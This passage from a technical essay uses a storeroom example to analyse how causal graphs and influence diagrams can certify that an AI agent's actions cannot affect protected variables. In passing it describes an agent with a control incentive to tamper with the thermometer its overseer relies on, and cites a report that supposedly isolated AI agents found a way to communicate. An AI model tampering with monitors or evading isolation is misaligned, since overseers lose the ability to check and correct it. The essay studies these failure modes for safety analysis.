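Some of Wang and colleagues' experiments used a threshold of 0.01, so the test would reject a link that completely determines the outcome whenever it acts.

Redundant variables cause a different problem. In the storeroom, L equals C + 6 exactly, so once either is known, the other adds nothing to the prediction of the breaker. Even with plenty of overloads on record, the tests of C and L would both come out negative, and the breaker would seem to have no cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude redundant variables, such as a robot arm's joint angles recorded together with the position of its hand.

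### What the learned graphs left out

Wang and colleagues tested the method in two kinds of simulation. In the chemical environment, an action changes the colour of one of ten objects, and the change spreads to other objects along a hidden causal graph. In the manipulation environment, a robot arm works at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that drifts at random, and three markers that affect nothing.

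The learned graphs were correct on 100% of possible arrows for two of the chemical graphs, 99.1% for the densest one, and 90.2% for manipulation. An earlier method, which penalises a model for using many inputs, scored 84.4% on manipulation. Wang and colleagues evaluated the graphs using the threshold that gave the best match to the true graph, which would be unknown in a real storeroom.

Despite its 90.2% accuracy, the method missed more than a third of the real arrows. Precision, the share of drawn arrows that were real, was 0.980, but recall, the share of real arrows that the method drew, was only 0.612. With 23 × 24 = 552 possible arrows, these figures imply that about 135 were real, and that the method missed about 52 of them and invented about two. A graph with no arrows would have scored about 76%.

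The missing arrows tended to be links that rarely have an effect. Many ran from the fixed cube and the drifting cube, which can block the arm, but contact with them was rare in the data. The breaker in the storeroom is the same type of link, because it has no effect for a long time and then has a large one.

Wang and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar states by moving the chemical objects, or the markers on the table, to positions that had never occurred in training, and measuring the predictions for the other variables. The causal model kept about the same accuracy, while dense models lost 60 to 90% of theirs in some of the complex environments. On one chemical graph, the causal model scored 97.3% on both familiar and unfamiliar states. A rival design that lets each variable depend on only one other fell from 88.0% on familiar states to 35.7% on unfamiliar ones.

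These results confirm what the theory implies about absent arrows. But the test changed only variables that do not affect the predicted ones, so the 52 missed links could not have lowered the score. The change was like hanging a lamp over the hall thermometer, and the test included nothing like fast charging.

Two years later, several of the same researchers revised the method in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They replaced its *explicit* models, which output a variable's next value directly, with *implicit* ones, which score many candidate values and select the one with the highest score. Implicit models are better at predicting sudden changes, such as when a robot's hand touches a block at rest. Using implicit models raised the accuracy of the learned graph from 87.5% to 90.5% in an environment with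 blocks, and from 82.6% to 85.5% in one where the robot uses a tool.

The two types of model also made different mistakes in the blocks environment. The explicit models tended to rely on spurious links, which hurt their performance on unfamiliar states, while the implicit models tended to miss links that were necessary but seldom active. The implicit models still had lower prediction error on both familiar and unfamiliar states. The researchers had again created the unfamiliar states by giving strange values to variables that don't affect the others.

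In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, a more recent successor, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) try to improve the data. Their agent alternates between learning a graph and exploring with it. It favours actions for which the causal model and a dense model make different predictions, then uses the new data to correct the graph. On the densest chemical graph, recall rose from 0.92 to 0.97, while precision fell from 0.97 to 0.96. When they combined this with the method that penalises many inputs, recall rose from 0.79 to 0.90.

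This can recover links that the dense model has picked up and the causal graph lacks. It is less likely to help with a link that has never acted. In the storeroom both models would predict that the power stays on under fast charging, so their agreement would give the robot no reason to investigate. (And if it did investigate, it would spoil the vaccines.)

### Why prediction error is the wrong score

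A *certificate of non-influence* is an argument from a graph that one variable cannot affect a protected variable, because no directed path leads from the first to the second. A *missed edge*, a real link that the graph leaves out, can make the certificate false. At worst, a spurious arrow suggests a path that doesn't exist and leads someone to withhold a certificate that would have been safe to give.

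Prediction error does not capture this difference. For example, two models of the storeroom could both be fitted to the log. Model A has every true arrow except the one from L to W. Model B has that arrow because someone added it from the wiring diagram. But Model B also has a spurious arrow from M to T, and it estimates the fridge temperature from the hall thermometer.

| State | True fridge temperature | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
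|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 5 °C | 5 °C | 5 °C |
| Lamp over the thermometer (M = 40 °C) | 5 °C | 5 °C | 7 °C |
| Fast charging | 20 °C | 5 °C | 5 °C |

Both models are wrong about fast charging, because Model B cannot learn the breaker's threshold from the log even though it has the arrow from L to W. Model A is therefore at least as accurate as Model B in every row, and any average of the rows would rank it at least as high. Yet only Model A would certify that the charger cannot affect the vaccines. Prediction error doesn't reveal this difference because it measures how well a model has learned its functions, and the certificate depends on which arrows are present.

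The accuracy of the graph is also a poor score, since it counts a missed arrow and a spurious one as equal mistakes. A more suitable measure would count the pairs of variables that are connected by a directed path in the true graph but not in the learned one. Recall for single arrows gives a rough idea of how often such paths are missed. If a method finds each arrow independently with probability 0.612, as in the manipulation environment, it finds all three links of a path like C → L → W → T with probability 0.612³, or about 0.23. Even at the recall of 0.97 that Cao and colleagues achieved on the densest chemical graph, it would miss about one such path in eleven. These estimates are rough because real misses are not independent, and a second route might reveal the influence anyway.

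## Testing a causal graph for a path to the protected variable

A certificate of non-influence depends only on which arrows the graph contains, so we can look for one without knowing the functions behind the arrows. The procedure is short:

1. Mark every variable that the novel state changes directly, whether by setting its value or by altering its mechanism.
2. Follow the arrows forward, marking each variable they lead to, until no arrow runs from a marked variable to an unmarked one.
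3. List the protected variables that now have a mark.

If the list is empty, the novel state cannot affect a protected variable, provided the graph is right and the first step missed nothing. The search follows each arrow at most once, so it is fast even on very large graphs.

| Novel state | Marked at the start | Reached by arrows | Is T on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charging | C | L, W, T | yes |
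| Small lamp over the hall thermometer | M | nothing | no |
| Lamp strong enough to heat the hall | M, R | T | yes |
| Breaker of a different type | W | T | yes |
| Fridge door wedged open | T | nothing more | yes |

The first step takes the most judgement, because a physical action rarely changes just one variable. If the fast setting also started a fan that blew warm air into the room, R would need a mark as well as C. If it is unclear whether a variable needs a mark, adding one is safer, because an extra mark can only lengthen the list.

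A predicted state may also list strange values without their causes. A reading of 40 °C on the hall thermometer could be due to a lamp or a hot room. Marking only M would miss the hot room, which does affect the fridge. If we don't know what caused a strange value, we should also mark everything upstream of it.

### Why an absent path is a guarantee

If no directed path leads from X to the protected variable P, then the intervention do(X = x) does not change the value of P, for any x or any setting of the noise terms.

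The proof uses repeated substitution, a method that Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, applied to this problem. We start with the function for P, replace each direct cause with its own function, and continue until only noise terms remain. For the fridge temperature, with e for noise, this gives:

```
T = f_T(W, R, e_T)
  = f_T(f_W(L), f_R(e_R), e_T)
  = f_T(f_W(f_L(C)), f_R(e_R), e_T)
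  = f_T(f_W(f_L(f_C(e_C))), f_R(e_R), e_T)
```

Every variable that appears during the substitutions has a directed path to P. P's direct causes have a path of one arrow, and each substitution brings in only the direct causes of a variable that already has a path. So if X has no path to P, it never appears, and the final formula does not use X's function. An intervention on X replaces only that function, so the formula for P stays the same. The intervention doesn't change the probabilities of the noise terms either, so P keeps its whole distribution, including its spread.

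This argument doesn't depend on the size of x, so the guarantee covers values that nobody has observed. M appears in none of the four lines above, but C appears in the third, where do(C = 16) replaces it with 16. Galles and Pearl point out that the effect of an intervention is well defined even for a value that X would never take by itself, such as when someone forces a wire in a logic circuit to a voltage that the circuit's inputs would not produce.

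The proof also doesn't require the noise terms to be independent, so the path test still works when there are hidden common causes, which can invalidate an estimate of an effect from records. But a hidden intermediate variable can make the test give the wrong answer. If the charger heated an unlisted battery pack that stood against the fridge, C would affect T through the battery pack, and a graph without an arrow from C to T would be wrong.

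A version of the theorem used by Everitt and colleagues allows for variables that are held fixed. If every directed path from X to P runs through one of those variables, X cannot affect P while they stay fixed. Engineers can use this to create a certificate where none existed. For example, a backup battery that kept the fridge powered at any circuit load would fix W at "on" and block the only path from the charger to the vaccines, at least until the battery ran out. The battery has to be in place, because the power having stayed on so far does not hold W fixed.

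### Why a path does not prove an effect

The converse of the theorem is false, as Makhija's example of two cancelling paths showed. A single path can also transmit no effect, even if each variable on it affects the next.

Suppose the charger's fast setting were 12 A instead of 16 A. The charger would still affect the load, a high enough load would still trip the breaker, and a tripped breaker would still warm the fridge. But the charger could raise the load only to 18 A, so it could not affect the fridge by itself. In Galles and Pearl's terms, causal influence is not *transitive*, since X can affect A, and A can affect P, without X affecting P.

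Galles and Pearl prove that the converse does hold for models they call *stable*. In a stable model, if one variable has no effect on another, this remains true however the functions change, as long as each function keeps the same inputs. The model of the storeroom with a 12 A charger is not stable, because a breaker with a lower rating would let the charger affect the fridge.

In their proof, they take any directed path from X to P and choose new functions with the same inputs so that a change in X passes along the path to P. We cannot determine from the graph alone whether the real system has those functions or harmless ones. So no test that uses only the graph could safely clear more states than the path test does.

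Experiments can reveal more about the functions, but they can also miss an effect. In another of Galles and Pearl's examples, X copies a fair coin toss, and Y is on exactly when X matches the coin. If nobody intervenes, Y is always on. If someone sets X to either heads or tails, Y is on half the time. An experimenter who compared only these two settings would find no difference and wrongly conclude that X has no effect on Y. The path test would have listed Y, because the graph contains an arrow from X to Y.

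Testing actions separately also doesn't show that they are safe together. If someone plugs an 8 A kettle into the storeroom circuit during slow charging, the load is 18 A and the breaker holds. Charging at 12 A without the kettle also gives 18 A. Doing both brings the load to 26 A and trips the breaker. Galles and Pearl prove that a joint change is harmless if each change is harmless at *every* fixed value of the other variable, but these two experiments test each change at only one value. Certificates from a graph can be combined, because if neither of two variables has a directed path to P, changing both cannot affect P.

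### What d-separation is for

Many texts on causal graphs concentrate on a different test, *d-separation*, which concerns information instead of influence. It determines whether learning one variable's value can give us any information about another, given what we already know. Unlike the path test, it includes paths whose arrows run in either direction. Whether such a path can carry information depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along it.

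| Pattern | Storeroom example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | C → L → W | open | blocked |
| Fork | M ← R → T | open | blocked |
| Collider | W → T ← R | blocked | open |

Knowing a descendant of a collider also opens the path, because it gives information about the collider. A path is open only if it is open at every variable between its ends. Two variables are *d-separated* given a set Z of known variables if no path between them is open. They are then independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If they are not d-separated, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution.

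The collider is the least intuitive of the three patterns. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, procrastination and test anxiety can be unrelated among students in general but related among those with low exam grades, because either trait can explain a low grade. In the storeroom, we normally can't infer anything about the charger from the room temperature. But if the fridge is found above 8 °C, then either the power is off or the room is over 50 °C (ignoring noise). If the room is at 20 °C, the power must be off, so the charger must have drawn more than 14 A.

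Using d-separation to judge influence can lead to errors in both directions. M and T are not d-separated when R is unknown, because the fork through R is open. Anyone who required d-separation would therefore refuse to rule out that the lamp affects the thermometer.

The opposite error, controlling for a variable on the causal path, is dangerous because it can hide a real effect. Fast charging can affect the fridge temperature by changing W, whether the fridge has power. C and T are d-separated given W, so once we know whether the fridge has power, knowing the charger current doesn't help us predict the temperature. An analyst who controlled for W would find no relation between charging and temperature, even with overloads in the data, and might wrongly conclude that fast charging is safe.

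A cause and its effect are each evidence about the other, but changing the effect does not change the cause. In an example from Galles and Pearl, wet pavement is evidence that a sprinkler is on, but wetting the pavement does not turn on the sprinkler.

The two tests agree if we first delete the arrows into X, as an intervention does, and condition on no other variable. X and P are then d-separated exactly when no directed path leads from X to P. This is because every remaining path from X starts with an arrow pointing away from X, and an open path cannot contain a collider, so all its arrows must point away from X.

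The directed-path test is therefore the right way to find out what an action can change, though not whether an agent has any reason to change it. D-separation is the right test for choosing sensors that could reveal a change in P, or variables to control for when estimating an effect from recorded data. It also shows which independences should appear in the data if the graph is correct.

### A parallel with computer security

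Security researchers face a similar problem when they need to show that one part of a program cannot affect another. In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer defined a property called *noninterference*. A program has this property if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs, which protects confidentiality. A corresponding version protects integrity by requiring that nothing an adversary controls can change the important variables.

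Zhang and colleagues define a comparable property for causal graphs, called *semantic separation*. Let u and v be two variables, and let Z be a set of variables to hold fixed. Start with any noise terms that give the variables in Z their required values. Then change u, and restore any variable in Z that this disturbs, repeating if a repair disturbs another. Each change or repair may alter only the noise terms of the variable itself and of upstream variables that have a route to it outside Z. At the end, u must have its new value and the variables in Z their old ones. The variables u and v are semantically separated if v ends with its starting value for every such sequence and every set of functions that fits the graph.

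The storeroom shows how this accounts for the collider rule. Let u be C and v be R. If Z is empty, changing the charger never changes the room temperature, so the two are separated. Now suppose T must stay at 5 °C. Raising C to 16 A cuts the power, and T rises to 20 °C. Since C has to stay at 16 A, the only repair the model allows is to cool the room to 5 °C. This changes R, so C and R are not separated given T.

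The main theorem is that semantic separation and d-separation are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues checked the proof with Rocq, a program that verifies each step. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) gives another machine-checked treatment, and its software library can return both the answer for a simple chain and the proof.

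The equivalence gives d-separation a meaning that does not involve probability. Semantic separation describes what happens to v in each individual case, under every set of functions the graph allows, whereas the standard theorem is about probability distributions, in which variables can be independent only because effects happen to cancel.

But semantic separation is stricter than necessary for a protected variable. It lets everything upstream of u vary, so M and T fail the test because a change in the room temperature alters both. The directed-path theorem provides the integrity version, which is better suited to judging an action because it lets only the variable that the action sets vary.

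The result also gives a way to refute a graph. Suppose two variables are d-separated in the graph with nothing held fixed. If an experimenter changes one of them by intervening only on that variable and those upstream of it, and the other changes, the graph is wrong. A single experiment is enough in principle, but the experimenter must be sure that nothing else changed, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave outside their framework. They also note that exact comparisons are questionable for continuous measurements. A difference of 0.1 °C in the fridge, for instance, could be noise.

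Passing such an experiment proves much less than failing it, because semantic separation must hold for every set of functions that fits the graph, and an experiment tests only the set that the actual world has. If the graph mistakenly omitted the arrow from L to W, experiments with the charger at 3 A, 10 A and 13 A would all leave the fridge unchanged and would not reveal the omission.

### Time and feedback

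The substitution proof relies on a graph without loops, but many real systems contain feedback. One appears in the storeroom if L means the current that actually flows:

```
L := C + 6 if W is on, otherwise 0
W := on if L ≤ 20, otherwise off
```

With slow charging, these equations have exactly one solution, in which L is 10 A and the power is on. With fast charging, they have none, because either state of the power leads to a contradiction. If the power is on, L is 22 A and the breaker should have tripped. If the power is off, L is zero and the breaker should be on. Galles and Pearl allow loops in a causal model only if the equations have exactly one solution for every setting of the noise, including after an intervention. The looped storeroom model meets this requirement for every entry in the log but fails it in the novel state.

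The remedy is to add the previous state to the model. An *unrolled* graph has a separate copy of each variable for each time step t:

```
L(t) := C(t) + 6 if W(t−1) is on, otherwise 0
W(t) := on if W(t−1) is on and L(t) ≤ 20, otherwise off
```

The arrows now run forward in time, or from C to L to W within one step, so they cannot form a loop. If fast charging starts at step 1, L(1) is 22 A and W(1) is off. From step 2 onwards, the current is zero and the power stays off. The path theorem applies to this graph, with the fridge temperature at each step as a separate protected variable.

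If each arrow takes one step to act, how far an action reaches depends on the *horizon*, the number of steps we look ahead. The table shows which variables a change in C can reach, first in the original storeroom graph and then in a version where the running fridge also warms the room, which adds an arrow from W to R.

| Horizon | Original graph | With W → R added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | C | C |
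| 1 step | C, L | C, L |
| 2 steps | C, L, W | C, L, W |
| 3 steps | C, L, W, T | C, L, W, T, R |
| 4 steps | C, L, W, T | all six variables |

Someone who looked only two steps ahead would conclude that fast charging can't affect the protected variable. Looking further ahead can add variables to the set it can affect, but never remove them. With n variables and the same arrows at every step, the set stops growing after at most n − 1 steps, because each step before that must add at least one variable. A finite search is therefore enough to check an unlimited horizon.

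The answer may not be very useful, however, because in a system with many feedback loops almost any action may eventually reach almost any variable. With one extra arrow, the charger can eventually affect everything in the storeroom, including the hall thermometer, although the effect might be too small to measure. A certificate with a time limit may still be possible. If the quickest route from C to T takes three steps, fast charging cannot affect the fridge before the third step. Such a certificate requires a reliable lower limit on the delay of each arrow.

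Actions can also create new arrows. If the robot plugged a heater into the fridge's circuit at step 5, the heater would affect the fridge from then on. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams. An unrolled graph can have different arrows at different steps, but someone has to foresee the change and draw the new arrows. The limit of n − 1 steps also no longer applies.

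The length of a step also matters, because unrolling replaces continuous time with separate moments and can hide what happens between them. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) points out that standard structural models allow only finitely many variables and so cannot represent a system that evolves in continuous time. If the steps were an hour long, an overload could trip the breaker and bring the current back to zero between two readings of L. The log would then show a power cut but no overload. A graph of such readings would need an arrow directly from C to the next value of W, because the readings of L would miss the overload that links them.

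### A false certificate from one missing arrow

If the analyst's graph of the storeroom lacks the arrow from L to W, as Model A did, the search from C marks L and stops. The analyst then wrongly certifies that fast charging cannot affect the vaccines.

The theorem still holds, but it applies to systems that fit the analyst's graph, and the storeroom does not fit it. Comparing the graph with the log would not reveal the error, because C and T are d-separated in the incorrect graph and independent in the log.

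Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis requires knowing the causal relationships. They expect the problem to be less severe for AI systems, because many of the relationships follow from design choices. But two things can be linked even when the designer intended to keep them separate. In a July 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

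One missing arrow is enough to produce a false certificate in the storeroom because only one route leads from the charger to the fridge. If the charger's heat also warmed the room, and the graph included that link, the analyst would still find the path C → R → T. In general, the smallest number of missing arrows that can produce a false certificate equals the largest number of directed paths from X to P that share no arrows. This follows from Menger's theorem in graph theory. The number depends on the true graph, which the analyst doesn't have.

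A certificate does not need the whole graph to be right, though. It is valid as long as no variable that the search reached has a direct effect on one that it did not reach. In the incorrect graph, the search from C reached C and L but not W, R, T or M. The certificate therefore rests on 2 × 4 = 8 absent arrows:

| From | Arrows that must not exist |
|---|---|
| C, charger current | C → W, C → R, C → T, C → M |
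| L, circuit load | L → W, L → R, L → T, L → M |

The analyst can then look for a physical reason why each link is impossible. For L → W, the wiring diagram shows that the link is possible, because the charger and the fridge share a breaker. In a real storeroom, C → R would also need checking, since chargers give off heat. To justify leaving out an arrow, the analyst must also rule out indirect routes through anything missing from the graph, such as an extension lead or a person who unplugs the fridge to make room for the charger.

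## Influence diagrams: what a policy can change and what it has reason to change

The directed-path test shows that the charger can affect the vaccines, but not whether the robot will choose the fast setting. That depends on what the robot gains from it, which the storeroom graph does not yet represent. An *influence diagram* is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for its *utility*, the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise.

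Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since at least 1984, mostly to help people make better choices. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used them to work out what an AI system would have reason to learn about or influence. One of its cases is a question-answering system that might gain by influencing events through its answers instead of only predicting them.

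### Adding a decision and a reward

A decision node has no mechanism until it is given a *policy*, a rule that picks a choice for each possible observation by the agent. With the policy filled in, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model. Arrows into a decision node represent the information available to the agent at that point, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains. No arrows leave a utility node.

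For the storeroom, let D be the robot's choice between slow and fast charging, and let B be the charge that the battery gains in an hour, in ampere-hours (Ah). Normally a tripped breaker would stop the charging too. To keep the two effects apart, suppose for now that the charger has a backup supply, which takes over as soon as the circuit loses power. Ignoring noise and losses, the new lines are:

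```
C := 4 if D = slow, 16 if D = fast
B := C
U := B
```

The graph now has two paths from the decision, D → C → B → U and D → C → L → W → T. Fast charging earns 16 and slow charging earns 4, so the only optimal policy is to charge fast, which trips the breaker and spoils the vaccines.

### Reasons to control a variable

Everitt and colleagues define the instrumental control incentive by a calculation. Let the agent follow an optimal policy, and pick a variable X. Work out X_d, the value X would have had if the decision had been d. Then set X to that value, leave the decision itself as it was, and compute the utility again. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

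E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where o is what the agent observes. The inequality means that part of what the agent gains or loses by its decision comes through X.

In the storeroom the optimal decision is fast and the alternative d is slow. The utility without any resetting is 16.

| Variable | Value under fast charging | Value under slow charging | Utility if only this variable is reset to its slow value | Control incentive? |
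|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, charger current | 16 A | 4 A | 4 | yes |
| B, charge gained | 16 Ah | 4 Ah | 4 | yes |
| L, circuit load | 22 A | 10 A | 16 | no |
| W, fridge power | off | on | 16 | no |
| T, fridge temperature | 20 °C | 5 °C | 16 | no |
| R, room temperature | 20 °C | 20 °C | 16 | no |
| M, hall thermometer | 20 °C | 20 °C | 16 | no |

We can get most of this table from the arrows alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it.

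The criterion is *sound*, meaning that without such a path there is no incentive in any model with that graph. If the path is missing, either no directed path leads from D to X or none leads from X to a utility node. In the first case, X_d is the value X already had, so resetting X changes nothing. The room temperature is an example. In the second case, which includes the fridge temperature, X can take any value without changing the utility.

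It is also *complete*, which means that no other test using only the graph could rule out more. To prove this, take any path from D through X to a utility node U. Let D be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every variable off the path to 0. The utility then equals D, so the only optimal choice is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. Resetting X to the value it would have had under D = 0 makes every later variable on the path 0, so the utility falls to 0. The incentive is therefore present in this model, and the graph alone cannot rule it out.

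As with the directed-path test, a missing path rules out the incentive, but a path only shows that it is possible. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has yet established how often the incentive is present when the graph allows it. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### Reasons to have an impact

Carey's thesis extends the work of Everitt and colleagues with a second concept, the *impact incentive*, which covers variables that an agent will affect whether or not it gains anything by doing so. The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy π′. It also needs a distance δ between values of X, and a threshold c above zero. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

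E[δ(X under π, X under π′)] > c

for some setting of the noise terms. (As printed, the definition applies only to variables that are *not* descendants of the decision. This is presumably a slip, since the theorem that follows requires the reverse.)

With slow charging as the baseline and distance measured in degrees, the optimal policy changes the fridge temperature, T, by 15 °C, so T has an impact incentive for any threshold below 15 °C. The other four variables whose values differ between the two settings in the table also have impact incentives. But if fast charging were the baseline, the optimal policy would match it, and no variable would have an impact incentive.

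Carey's criterion is that a single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive on a set of variables if and only if both a variable in that set and a utility node are descendants of the decision D. They can lie on separate paths from D. If no variable in the set is a descendant of D, every policy leaves the set unchanged. If no utility node is a descendant of D, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If both are descendants, we can again let the variables along the two paths copy D. Any optimal policy must then choose 1, which sets the protected variable to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 leaves it at 0.

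A policy can change the fridge temperature, but there is no incentive to control it. T and U both descend from D, but the paths to them split at C, and no path leads from T to U. A designer who checked only for control incentives would judge the fridge safe, even though the best available policy in this storeroom destroys the fridge's contents.

Even the impact criterion cannot replace the directed-path test. Suppose the robot's reward depended only on how neatly it stacked boxes, which the charger setting does not affect. No utility node would then descend from D, so the graph would rule out an impact incentive on T. But a robot with no reason to prefer either setting might still choose the fast one, by default or at random, and the vaccines would spoil.

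### Side effects and means

Researchers define "side effect", a natural term for the warm fridge, in different ways. Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, notes that one influential definition in AI safety counts any negative effect that the reward function leaves out. Ashton prefers a definition closer to the law, under which the intended outcomes are those a policy is meant to bring about, plus every intermediate outcome necessary for them. Side effects are any other outcomes the policy causes.

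The two definitions disagree when harm is a means to an end. In a version of the example where the charger has no backup supply and the robot can unplug the fridge, a tripped breaker stops the charging, so fast charging with the fridge plugged in earns nothing. With the fridge unplugged, the load is only 16 A, the breaker holds, and the battery gains 16 Ah. The reward function does not include the fridge's power supply, so under the first definition the loss of that supply is a side effect. Under Ashton's definition the loss is intended, because the charging depends on it. There is also a control incentive on the fridge's current draw, since restoring it to 6 A would trip the breaker and the battery would not gain the 16 Ah.

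The rise in temperature is a side effect under both definitions. Ashton worries that calling a harm a side effect subtly reduces responsibility for it, although the law can still assign blame. A person who unplugged the fridge knowing it would almost certainly warm up would have acted with *knowledge*, the level of culpability just below purpose.

The distinction also affects which remedy will work. A *path-specific objective* can remove an unwanted control incentive by scoring the agent as if its decision could not affect the delicate variable. This does not protect the fridge temperature, because the robot's decision never affected its reward through that temperature. An *impact measure* adds a penalty for moving a variable away from its baseline. With the backup supply restored and a penalty of λ Ah for each degree, fast charging earns 16 − 15λ and slow charging still earns 4, so slow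 charging earns more once λ exceeds 0.8.

Carey points out that such a penalty creates a control incentive, because T now has an arrow to the utility. For a protected variable this may be what we want, as the robot gains a reason to keep the fridge at 5 °C. But the penalty works only if the robot foresees its effect on the temperature. If its model lacks the arrow from L to W, the robot predicts no change in temperature and no penalty, so it charges fast.

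### Where the analysis can go wrong

Both incentives are defined by what happens under optimal policies, but real agents are often not optimal. With the ordinary charger, which has no backup supply, and a robot that cannot unplug the fridge, fast charging earns 0 and slow charging earns 4. The optimal robot therefore charges slowly, and the vaccines are safe. Its control incentive on the power supply W happens to protect the fridge as well. But a robot that learned from the storeroom's log has never seen the power fail. It would expect 16 Ah from the fast setting and choose it, and the power would fail, leaving the battery flat and the fridge warm.

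With slow charging as the baseline, T carries neither incentive in this model, yet the vaccines spoil. Carey defines a related notion, *intent*, in a model of the agent's beliefs instead of the true model, but that wouldn't help here because the robot believes the fridge stays cold. The graphical criterion for impact still lists T because it covers every model that fits the true graph.

The diagram must also be complete. Suppose someone checks the fridge and disconnects the robot after half an hour if the fridge is warm. This adds a route from T back to B. In the version with the backup supply, fast charging now gives the robot 8 Ah instead of 16, which is still better than slow charging, but the robot would get the full 16 if the fridge stayed cold. The robot therefore has a control incentive on T, which the smaller diagram ruled out. If the person relies on the fridge's own thermometer,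 the robot would have a control incentive on that too, and could gain as much by tampering with it as by keeping the vaccines cold.

All the arrows have to be causal, including those upstream of the decision. Everitt and colleagues note that some older kinds of influence diagram guarantee this only downstream. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for building diagrams that respect causal structure. It creates one value node for each variable that contributes value of its own, and draws arrows into that node from the variable and its direct effects. This could save some work in placing the utility nodes, but the algorithm takes the causal graph as an input, so an edge missing from the graph would also be missing from the diagram.

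Deciding what counts as the agent is a harder problem. Carey describes a system trained by *Q-learning*, which estimates the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as an agent maximising reward, it has a control incentive on the next state of its environment, because the reward depends on that state. If we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its utility is the estimate, and its effect on the next state is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both cases, and any harm it does may be just as finely tuned to the reward. This seems a serious weakness in using "no incentive" as a safety claim, and Carey leaves it to further research. The directed-path test avoids the problem, because the path from the action to the next state exists under either description.

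### Several decisions and several agents

The criteria above cover one decision at a time. When there are several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on the policy at the others. In Carey's example, an agent sets the two digits of a lock whose code is 9, 9. If it sets the first digit to 9, it has a control incentive on the second. If it sets the first to 8, the incentive disappears because the lock will not open whatever the second digit is.

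Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that hold under all policies, under all optimal policies, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy, optimal or not. The last condition is the weakest, and it can be excluded by replacing every decision except one with a chance variable and applying the single-decision criterion to the resulting graph. If the criterion rules out the incentive, none of the four versions can hold at the remaining decision. This test works for both control and impact incentives.

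*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses an older concept, *strategic reliance*, to find which decisions need joint analysis. One decision relies on another if changing the policy at the second can stop an optimal rule at the first from being optimal. The robot's charging decision relies on the decision whether to unplug the fridge, since fast charging is best with the fridge unplugged and worst with it plugged in. An analyst who studied the charger assuming the fridge stays plugged in would miss the policy that earns the most.

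*MONA* (2025) applies the control criterion to a training method that makes an agent optimise each action for its immediate results and an overseer's approval, without regard to later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The paper proves that a MONA agent has one only on the current step's state and rewards. This removes a reason to steer the future, but the diagram still has arrows from each state to the next. If the fridge takes several steps to warm up, a MONA agent's choice of charger setting can spoil the vaccines just as an ordinary agent's can, unless the overseer foresees the damage and withholds approval.

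Other people and systems in the storeroom may also have aims of their own. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that an ordinary influence diagram models the choices of a single agent, and that strategic interaction requires a multi-agent version. Carey expects that assuming the others act rationally could rule out some incentives that the single-agent criteria allow, because it limits what the others might do. But Carey also expects that if they know the robot's policy and adapt to it, the policy can influence them by routes that the original graph does not show. For example, staff who learned that the robot tended to unplug the fridge might move the vaccines to another room, an effect that no arrow from D represents.

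## Testing for influence in one particular state

A causal graph for a whole system has to include every causal link that could ever operate. If the robot could bump the fridge door open when it drives past, the graph needs an arrow from the robot's movements to the fridge temperature, even while the robot is parked across the room. After a few such additions, nearly every variable has a directed path of only a few steps to every other. The directed-path test then lists every protected variable for every action, which is correct but doesn't help in choosing between actions.

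Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, give the example of a robot with two arms. The causal graph needs arrows from each arm to the other because the arms can touch, even though they are usually too far apart to interact. They argue that, for the same reason, the full graph of most practical systems is almost completely connected.

### Graphs for one region of states

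A *local causal graph* is the full graph without the arrows that are inactive in a particular state or region of states. Pitis and colleagues choose a region of states and actions and restrict every mechanism to inputs from that region. If changing X within the region never changes the output of Y's mechanism, they remove the arrow from X to Y.

In the storeroom, the region could be all loads up to 20 A. The power is always on in this region, so the arrow from L to W disappears and no path leads from the charger to the fridge. This shows that charging at 10 A is harmless, which the full graph could not show.

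The certificate is valid only while the system stays inside the region. Pitis and colleagues require both the old and the new value of a changed variable to lie in it. Fast charging takes the load to 22 A, which is outside the region, so the local graph for slow charging does not apply. To know where the region ends, we need the breaker's rating, a kind of number that the full path test did not need.

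A region can also be too small to reveal a link. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) describes an earlier method, ELDEN, that finds local links from partial derivatives, which measure how much one variable responds to a tiny change in another. At 22 A the breaker has tripped, and it would also have tripped at 21.9 A or 22.1 A. The derivative is therefore zero, and the link from L to W would look inactive even though an overload has cut the power. To judge fast charging, we have to compare 22 A with 10 A rather than with 21.9 A.

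### Building new data out of old

Pitis and colleagues used local graphs to enlarge the data from which an agent learns. Their method, Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CoDA), works on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state:

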